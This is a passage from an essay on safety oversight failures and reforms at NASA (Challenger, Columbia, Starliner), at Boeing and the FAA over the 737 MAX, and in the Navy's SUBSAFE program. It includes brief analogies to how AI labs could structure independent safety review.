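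Nobody had invited a safety representative to that discussion, and none sat on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown. The commission called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". It also found that NASA had expected Thiokol to prove the launch unsafe, when the company should have had to prove it safe.

The O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, though the design did not allow for erosion. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission found that NASA and Thiokol managers came to accept the problem as "unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk". Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance", meaning that repeated exceptions to a rule come to seem normal. Unlike in cases of structural secrecy, where people don't see the danger, the managers saw it repeatedly, and each safe landing made it less alarming.

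The commission wanted an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created a headquarters office without that authority. Each center that worked on human spaceflight kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director.

### The 1996 contract and the staff cuts

The shuttle program's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the *Columbia* accident. From 1994, the White House also required NASA to cover any space station overruns from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program.

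In 1995, an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended hiring one main contractor, reducing NASA's oversight, and shrinking the safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". At Kennedy Space Center, NASA had always had a government engineering team and a contractor team check each other's work. José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Bill Clinton to warn that NASA was removing some of those checks to save money.

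NASA signed the contract on October 1, 1996, with United Space Alliance, a company owned by Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Boeing soon acquired Rockwell's half. The contractor took over many inspections from NASA employees, while NASA audited the work and kept the decision to launch. United Space Alliance had to meet safety conditions to earn performance fees, and it received 35 percent of any savings it made.

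Between 1993 and 2002, NASA's own shuttle staff fell from 3,781 to 1,718, and its contractors' shuttle staff fell from 26,310 to 15,744. Some of the early cuts probably removed waste. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that combining contracts had by itself added technical risk, but it concluded that transferring responsibilities had complicated the program's structure and made communication harder.

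That same year, NASA reversed one of its post-*Challenger* reforms by moving management of the shuttle program from headquarters back to Johnson Space Center in Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, called this "a safety issue" and resigned when he lost the argument. He returned in 2002 as NASA's head of safety.

His new office had little power over the program. In its chapter on organizational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the program for money and other resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. In meetings, they might have to challenge program engineers who had more data and better tools.

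### How falling foam became a maintenance problem

A layer of foam kept ice from forming on the outside of the shuttle's external tank, which held extremely cold liquid fuel. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet debris damaged *Columbia* on the first shuttle flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles.

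Foam continued to come off on most flights. NASA could declare a serious problem an "in-flight anomaly", which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. After a large piece of foam came off in 1983, they closed the anomaly because they had repaired the tiles, although they had not stopped the foam from falling.

That piece came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the front attachment between tank and orbiter. The Board later found that the same ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check, or about 10 percent. NASA had missed two of the seven until the Board asked it to look again.

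In October 2002, a chunk of this ramp struck one of the boosters during a flight of *Atlantis*. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly. Managers instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause. This was the first time they had handled a known loss from the ramp this way. The deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

At the review before the first of those flights, the tank's project manager said the tank was safe to fly. He argued that the ramp's design had not changed and that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. The first claim was wrong, and the second treated past luck as evidence of safety. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not lose foam, partly because it left out several earlier losses. O'Connor questioned the project's reasoning, and participants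 agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue".

Safety staff attended this time, unlike in 1986, but they presented a poor calculation of their own. Their objection led to a change in the wording but no change to the tank.

### A damage estimate by engineers new to the tool

*Columbia* took off on January 16, 2003, with seven astronauts. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day, and Boeing engineers worked through the holiday weekend to estimate the damage.

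They used an equation called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (Sₜ^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρₚ is its density. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Sₜ and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. For debris of a given shape and speed, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth. The number 0.0195 came from experiments, so there was little reason to trust the equation for impacts very different from those engineers had tested.

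| | Range for which engineers had checked Crater | Estimate for *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile itself, which could have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had tended to exaggerate the damage in tests with small debris, and because its equation did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. The point about the tougher layer was reasonable, but the other reason assumed that a pattern seen in small pieces would hold for one 400 times as large.

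Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had always performed or supervised Crater analyses, but the company finished transferring the job to Houston that month. *Columbia*'s flight was the first without the California team's direct involvement. The engineer in Houston had formal training and Boeing's certification, but had used Crater only twice. He had doubts about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but didn't consult the more experienced engineers.

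A training course can more easily teach someone how to run a calculation than when to distrust the answer. That judgment is the kind of sticky information von Hippel described, and the people who had it were still mostly in California. However, the older team might have reached the same conclusion, because nobody had tested Crater on foam this big. The Houston engineers also knew they were uncertain, which is why they wanted photographs.

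Their most serious mistake concerned the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon rather than tile. A similar formula for this material, based on tests with ice, predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the panel would survive and ran no further analysis, although some of them were uncomfortable with this. In findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the Board concluded that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge.

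### Three requests for pictures of the wing

The US military could have tried to photograph *Columbia* in orbit. NASA and contractor staff asked for such pictures three times in five days.

1. On January 17, the head of the photo analysts, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
2. On January 21, Bob White of United Space Alliance called Lambert Austin, a manager at Johnson, because White's employees were worried.
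3. Later that day, the engineers assessing the damage had their NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, send a request through the engineering department. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

Austin and Hale both contacted the military without first asking Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. When Ham found out, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers analyzing the strike. NASA canceled its request to the military on the morning of January 22, about 90 minutes after making it, and the engineers took this as a final refusal.

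According to notes obtained by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Ham said NASA could do nothing even if the pictures showed damage. The Board later described a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home. Managers also doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, though nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could see.

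Two safety officials heard about a possible request. One had been told that the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for a problem within its past experience. The other, O'Connor, left the decision to the shuttle's managers. He probably cared about the risk, since he had given up his job over safety seven years earlier, but his office was used to advising the program and had no analysis of its own to support an objection.

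NASA had responded differently to a similar debris strike on *Atlantis* in 1988. Mission Control told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm, an arm that *Columbia* did not carry in 2003. *Atlantis* returned with 707 marks and a missing tile, and its commander thought a thick aluminum plate under the gap might have prevented a burn-through. By 2003, managers seemed to remember the safe landing more clearly than how close the shuttle had come to being lost.

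*Columbia* broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

### Was it the structure or the schedule?

NASA was under severe pressure that winter. The White House had effectively put the space station on probation, and NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a major section of the station, on February 19, 2004. That would have taken ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior officials told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but the Board believed their employees, who said there was.

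The pressure also affected how managers thought about the foam. Ham was helping to prepare the next shuttle flight, which NASA would have to postpone if foam turned out to be dangerous. On January 21, she looked up the argument that the tank project had made in October and told her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She mostly wanted a better argument for the next launch, but she should also have asked what its weakness meant for the crew in orbit.

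"Production pressure" can't fully explain the two accidents, although NASA's own training slides, *Technical Authority Process*, attribute both to it. NASA began accepting foam losses in the early 1980s, long before the Node 2 deadline or the 1996 contract. Photographing the wing would have interrupted some experiments, but it wouldn't have delayed Node 2 unless the pictures showed something NASA needed to know anyway.

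The organization's structure better explains why the engineers lost. They needed pictures to show that the damage might be serious, but managers wanted them to establish a requirement for the pictures first. Under NASA's rules, their team should also have become a "Tiger Team" with a recognized place in the mission, but nobody gave it that status, so no shuttle manager was in charge of it. Rocha sent his request for pictures through the engineering department, and managers treated it as something the engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

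Still, structure alone didn't decide the outcome. In 1988, NASA had much the same safety offices, and it inspected the damage. An independent reviewer in 2003 might also have shared the common belief that foam was harmless. The two explanations overlap, because the shuttle program's budget helped determine its structure. Chapter 8 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report traces the program's structure, culture and safety system to earlier decisions about money and policy. The staff cuts, for example, belong to both explanations. Most likely, the schedule gave managers a reason to prefer good news, and the structure left nobody outside the program with both the duty and the means to check it.

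### The technical authority NASA created, then changed

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, modeled partly on the Navy's submarine safety program. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

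If such a body had existed, the managers in October 2002 could not have treated an anomaly as an "action" on their own. They would have needed signed permission from someone outside the program to keep breaking the rule against debris. That requirement doesn't guarantee a better decision, but it makes it harder for an exception to become normal without anyone deciding that it should.

NASA set up its first version of the technical authority in 2005. The chief engineer gave individual engineers around the agency authority over particular technical subjects, so it was more of a network than a department. Michael Griffin became NASA's Administrator that April. After the shuttle's first flight since the Columbia accident, he and the chief engineer moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centers.

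An article republished by NASA (2013) says the agency was revising its management rules to make accountability clearer and to prepare for missions to the Moon and Mars. There was also a practical case for the change, since engineers in a large department can consult colleagues who know the hardware, while a scattered network may struggle to keep up with a program. But a center also wants the work that programs bring, so its engineers are less separate from those programs than the Board had intended. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists separate authorities in the revised system for engineering, safety, and health and medicine.

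An early test came in 2006, when the program's managers wanted to launch the shuttle *Discovery* but O'Connor and the chief engineer objected because foam might come off another part of the tank. The dispute went up to Griffin, who approved the launch. In another article republished by NASA (2013), he argued that the process had worked well because a decision this important deserved top management's attention.

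He had a point, since in 1986 and 2003 the engineers' doubts never reached anyone so senior. *Discovery* also landed safely, although after *Challenger* and *Columbia* a safe landing is poor evidence that the decision was right. The Administrator made the final decision, and he was responsible for NASA's schedule and budget as well as its safety. The objectors could make him hear their case but had no power to stop the launch.

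Some of the experts who had assessed NASA's return to flight after *Columbia* wrote that the organizational and behavioral problems were "still pervasive throughout the human spaceflight programs", in remarks published by SpaceRef. In February 2017, 14 years after the accident, NASA began an internal review of whether its technical authorities still met the Board's intent, including where their funding came from (NASA, 2018). NASA clarified aspects of the authorities' role again in December 2023, in a revised policy directive (NASA, 2023). An earlier revision of the directive had updated the process for formal dissent.

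### Starliner and who accepted the risk

On June 5, 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a test flight planned for eight to 14 days. It lost maneuverability as it approached the International Space Station but regained it before docking. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts stayed on the station for about nine months.

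NASA published an investigation of the Starliner flight in February 2026 and classified it as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware. They made 61 recommendations, according to Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar (2026), and NASA said it would not fly another crew on Starliner until the technical problems were solved. Boeing said the report would reinforce its existing efforts to improve the capsule, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

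Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, acknowledged that NASA shared responsibility with the contractor. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," he said in a statement reproduced by Cowing (2026) in *NASA Reclassifies Starliner Crew Flight As A Class A Mishap*. Garcia had raised this difficulty in 1995. A customer can pay a contractor to design and inspect a vehicle, but it still needs enough engineers of its own to judge the result.

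Having all three technical authorities in 2024 did not stop NASA from launching a crew on a capsule that wasn't ready. But once the capsule was in orbit, NASA took the engineering doubts seriously and chose not to bring the astronauts home in it. That choice was easier than the one in 2003 because the crew could wait on a space station and return in another spacecraft.

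## Boeing 737 MAX: who the engineers reported to

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether Boeing's airliners are safe to fly, but it delegates much of that work to Boeing. More than 1,000 Boeing employees check the company's designs and planes on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays and manages them. Some of them knew of problems with the 737 MAX and did not tell the FAA. After two MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing changed whom its engineers and reviewers report to.

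### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

A manufacturer has to show that a new design meets federal safety rules, and the FAA has to confirm it. For more than 50 years, the agency has delegated some of that checking to people in the industry, as regulators in other countries do, because it has too few engineers to check a whole airliner and the manufacturer's specialists usually know the design best. The system also had a good record, with only one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018.

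Before the MAX, the FAA changed how it delegated certification work, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains. Under the old system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. From 2009, it authorized Boeing as an organization, and Boeing chose and managed the engineers, known as authorized representatives. Their questions for the FAA now went through Boeing managers and advisers, partly because the agency's experts had been getting too many inquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems thought the change had removed a check. Under the old system, the engineer told the *Seattle Times*, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity" of the FAA's decisions.

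Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had between 42 and 45 staff, about two dozen of them engineers. The agency meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep new or critical features for itself. In 2013, it gave Boeing 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, but by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, but later delegated those too.

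### How the danger of MCAS got lost

The MAX was the twelfth new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

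In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that it had not been required to share the documents.

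In June 2013, Boeing staff discussed what to call the software, MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as "a new function" might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest went on to order 200 planes, with an option on 191 more. A Boeing lawyer told the committee in 2020 that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee answered that the name was for use inside the company, according to the same record.

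In March 2016, late in the MAX's development, its general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign of MCAS that let the software move the stabilizer further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. If different people took them without knowing of each other's work, this was closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy than to concealment, but pilots lost the information either way. Boeing also did not reassess the more powerful version of MCAS or analyze how it might fail.

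Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds. He said he had relied on the advice of the program's engineers. He was responsible for key design decisions and said of the engineers that "all of them worked for me", but none of them reported to him.

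Several people at Boeing noticed parts of the problem. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. After a June 2016 test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing made small adjustments but decided there was "no real requirement violation", and the FAA never heard about the concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety," but acknowledged that a pilot could end up fighting MCAS with the plane badly out of balance.

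On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. A faulty reading had caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The same plane had the same problem the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain wrote down several of the warnings but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew did not know what had saved the plane. On March 10, 2019, another bad reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

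The committee found another failure to report a problem, this time after the plane had entered service. In August 2017, Boeing complained to a supplier that on most MAX planes, pilots would not get the warning meant to tell them when the two sensors disagreed. An authorized representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes on which the warning did not work. The FAA did not consider the warning essential to safety, but Boeing had to make it work because it was part of the approved design.

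The House committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and their language is often harsher than their evidence requires. They concede that not all of these failures to disclose broke FAA rules. But they quote many of Boeing's own emails and minutes, which makes the sequence of events hard to dispute.

### Boeing's survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it.

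The committee reports the first result inconsistently, saying in one place that 39 percent had "experienced" pressure and in another that they had perceived "potential" pressure. A representative could think a colleague was at risk of pressure without having been pressured. The second result is more informative because it concerns what the representatives expected from their employer. The survey covered representatives across Boeing, so it can't show that pressure silenced the ones who knew about MCAS.

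Teal and Leverkuhn both knew about the survey and did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. Their program had a countdown clock in its conference room, which Leverkuhn called an "excitement generator". Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule. An employee who wanted another month to study MCAS could see that the company valued keeping to the schedule, though neither the clock nor the stock options prove that anyone skipped necessary work.

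The FAA was under pressure as well. In a survey of its aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed nobody would address their safety concerns. One respondent wrote that dealing with Boeing was like going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only 1,814 of the 7,147 staff responded, so discontented employees may have been overrepresented.

### New reporting lines after the crashes

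Boeing's board set up a committee in 2019 to review how the company designed planes, and adopted the committee's recommendations later that year. Under the new structure, all of Boeing's engineers would report up to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. The chief engineer reports to the chief executive. A new Product and Services Safety organization would report to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board.

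In 2021, Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, under the chief engineer. It also separated the administration of its FAA-delegated reviewers from the design engineers and the business units. In 2022, it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the reviewers on problems at work.

On paper, the new reporting structure answered Teal's complaint that the engineers both worked for him and didn't work for him, since every engineer now had a clear reporting line to one senior engineer. It also resembled the independent technical authority that investigators had wanted NASA to create after *Columbia*. But the designers and the people who checked their designs still had the same boss at the top. A chief engineer is probably a better judge of a sensor failure than a sales executive, but also has a stake in the engineers' designs.

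Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, who began investigating whistleblowers' complaints in April 2019, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and Boeing had not shared its own 2012 result on that question. The reorganization was very new at the time, so the finding is better evidence of the habits it had to change than of its effects.

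### What the expert panel found in 2024

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, which required outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated powers. The panel began work in March 2023, and its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024. Its members held more than 250 interviews, visited six Boeing locations, and read over 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, so the panel may have heard less criticism than it otherwise would have.

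The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, which help decide whom the company sends home when work is short. Some reviewers said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or they received new assignments they had not asked for.

Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had barely met their new ones, although the reporting structure had changed "on paper". Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. The company also had to audit each reviewer's work for the FAA every year, and the reviewer's ordinary company supervisor, who had authority over their pay and career, was involved in the audits. The panel worried that this could undermine the reviewer's independence.

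Boeing was trying to let reviewers work closely with designers without depending on them for pay, as OpenAI might do with its safety staff. Three years later, Boeing had not fully managed this. A large engineering company depends on people who know each other's work, so a reviewer's old supervisor is often the best judge of the reviewer's ability. The separation also made some reviewers and designers reluctant to discuss whether a design met the rules, in case someone called the conversation interference. Reviewers need those conversations to find out what worries the designers.

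The panel had other reasons to doubt that Boeing's changes were working:

- Employees distrusted the anonymity of the company's Speak Up reporting system and preferred to tell their managers, whose records of such reports were patchy.
- A manager could end up investigating a complaint from within the manager's own reporting chain.
- Experienced reviewers were leaving, and Boeing was not replacing them fast enough.
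- Boeing could not supply measurements of whether its efforts to protect the reviewers had succeeded.
- Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

FAA staff told the panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's own reviewers, without consulting them. A Boeing reviewer could therefore resist pressure from the company and still be overruled through an agreement with FAA managers, which no reorganization within Boeing would prevent.

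In the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one. The panel acknowledged that Boeing was still making its changes, so some of the panel's criticisms may be out of date.

### The door plug and Boeing's powers in 2026

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a section of fuselage called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded in June 2025 that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Factory workers had removed the plug for a repair, and no one had recorded the removal as required, so nobody checked the bolts. The board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight by Boeing,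 and found that the FAA's inspections had failed to deal with repeated problems of the same kind.

This accident is a weak test of the 2019 reorganization, which mainly changed who engineers reported to. A design engineer would not have known that somebody had opened a door plug, whoever they reported to. But the accident does show the limits of what Boeing had fixed. In 2018, Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the company's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, had warned the factory's general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality. Pierson says he told the manager that the military would stop production in such a case, and that the manager answered, "the military is not a profit-making organization".

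The FAA has since given Boeing back the power to certify that its planes are airworthy, which is required before an airline can take delivery. The FAA had taken over this job for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that Boeing and the FAA had certified planes in alternating weeks since September 2025 and had reached similar findings. The agency therefore let Boeing certify all of these planes again in July 2026. FAA inspectors would remain in the factories, where they could look for defects earlier.

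The weekly turns were a sensible trial because the FAA could compare Boeing's results with its own instead of relying on the company's assurances. However, Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may have been especially careful. The trial also concerned finished planes, and MCAS was a design fault, so a plane built exactly as Boeing intended would still have had the dangerous software. Comparing inspections also can't show whether Boeing's reviewers would now tell the FAA about a bad simulator result.

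### Did reporting lines matter most?

The main alternative explanation is that Boeing based the design of MCAS on bad assumptions and the FAA's rules let them through. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately address adding new technology to an existing model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

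Boeing and the FAA said in their defense that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that if a plane that follows the rules crashes twice in five months, the rules need to be fixed. This is a fair answer to the FAA, which was responsible for the rules, but it also weakens the case against the reporting lines. A reviewer with no connection to Boeing, working from the same guidance, might also have accepted a single sensor and a four-second response.

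The June 2016 test flight supports this view. When the authorized representative raised concerns, the people who discounted them were mostly fellow engineers and test pilots, and the record does not show a business manager ordering anyone to drop the subject. Moving those engineers to another department would not necessarily have changed their minds. According to an international review commissioned by the FAA, the agency's specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other controls if they had known its details, which makes inadequate disclosure the main failure.

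Still, the reporting lines help explain why nobody told the FAA about the 10-second reaction time. The rules did not require representatives to report a worrying test, so disclosure depended on the judgment of people whose employer wanted to avoid extra training. The system also made it harder for them to talk informally with the agency. Under the old arrangement, a reviewer might have mentioned the result to an FAA contact without thinking of it as an accusation.

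The most direct remedy for MCAS would have been a duty to report such results to the FAA, along with enough FAA engineers to understand them. The agency accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general was not sure that the agency's oversight could detect the next serious problem among Boeing's reviewers. The inspector general's report concluded that "much work remains," according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

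Congress tightened the rules, and the new requirements significantly prolonged certification of the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, which the FAA approved in August 2026 (AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026)). The FAA approved the largest, the MAX 10, in October, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026)). Boeing had planned to introduce that plane in 2020. The FAA can delay a plane for years, which no reviewer inside Boeing could ever do, but it still needs someone to tell it what to look for.

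## Navy submarines and Air Force launches: independent technical review kept or restored

Like the FAA, the US Navy and Air Force have to judge complicated machines that private companies build, and both pay engineers outside the manufacturer to check them. The Navy has run SUBSAFE, a submarine safety program, since 1963, and the *Columbia* investigators recommended that NASA learn from it. The Air Force relies on the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, for independent checks on its rockets. In the 1990s the Air Force loosened its checking, lost three expensive satellites in less than nine months, and then returned to its earlier methods. A House committee examined both programs as possible models for NASA in October 2003, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

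### What the Navy learned from *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave a House committee its best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could normally surface by using compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks, but ice apparently blocked the air pipes.

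*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of those were substandard. If the untested joints were similar, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. The shipyard therefore had evidence of the danger before the dive, but the schedule had limited the investigation.

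The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The program's only purpose is to keep seawater out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if some gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. This narrow scope lets the Navy list the parts that matter for flooding in "boundary books" and apply its strictest rules to those parts alone.

### Three offices and a request for an exception

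SUBSAFE divides power among three offices in Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships. A program manager runs the construction or maintenance of particular submarines, including its cost and schedule. The technical authority is responsible for the safety requirements. The submarine safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work. Before a submarine goes on sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Sullivan testified that each of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

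A NASA team studied this system in 2002 and found that the managers of new submarines and the safety office reported to the top of the Navy by different routes (NASA, 2002, *NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange*, interim report). The separation was weaker for submarines already in service, because their program managers reported to the same deputy commander as the safety office.

Suppose a shipyard is overhauling a submarine and finds that a replacement seawater valve does not quite meet the specification. A better valve will take three months to arrive. The program manager wants the submarine back at sea but cannot waive the requirement. The shipyard can approve a minor departure only if the technical authority has already delegated that power to it, within set limits. Otherwise it has to make a formal request.

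The request goes to a "technical warrant holder", an engineer with formal authority over that subject. The engineer identifies the risk and discusses it with the program manager and the safety office, then may refuse the request or approve the valve with conditions, such as a limit on the submarine's depth or speed until a shipyard replaces the part. The departure then goes into the submarine's records, where auditors can find it. For a submarine still under construction, the Navy rarely accepts exceptions, and both the technical authority and the safety office must agree to each one.

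In October 2002, the shuttle's managers avoided this kind of decision by giving the foam problem a different label. A Navy program manager would have needed a signature from someone with no responsibility for the schedule. Attaching conditions to an approval also gives a reviewer an alternative to approving everything or stopping everything. An AI lab could let its staff use a model but deny the model internet access until it passes another test.

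### Fewer submarine losses

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Sullivan testified that it had since lost only USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the program's first 50 years.

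The long comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because 13 of the 16 losses came before the end of the Second World War. From 1946 to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about eight more in the next 50 years, so losing one is still a large improvement. But better designs, navigation and training probably contributed. Sullivan said the evidence suggested that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of *Scorpion*.

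The separate safety office does not account for the program's whole record, because the Navy created it only in September 1985. A year earlier, the command had ordered an evaluation of the program. The new office's audits and a group of senior reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals. Discipline had been slipping even though the program had gone two decades without losing a certified submarine, and the Navy discovered this by inspecting the work. Sullivan later warned of the same cycle of success, complacency and tragedy in a lecture reported by Naval Sea Systems Command.

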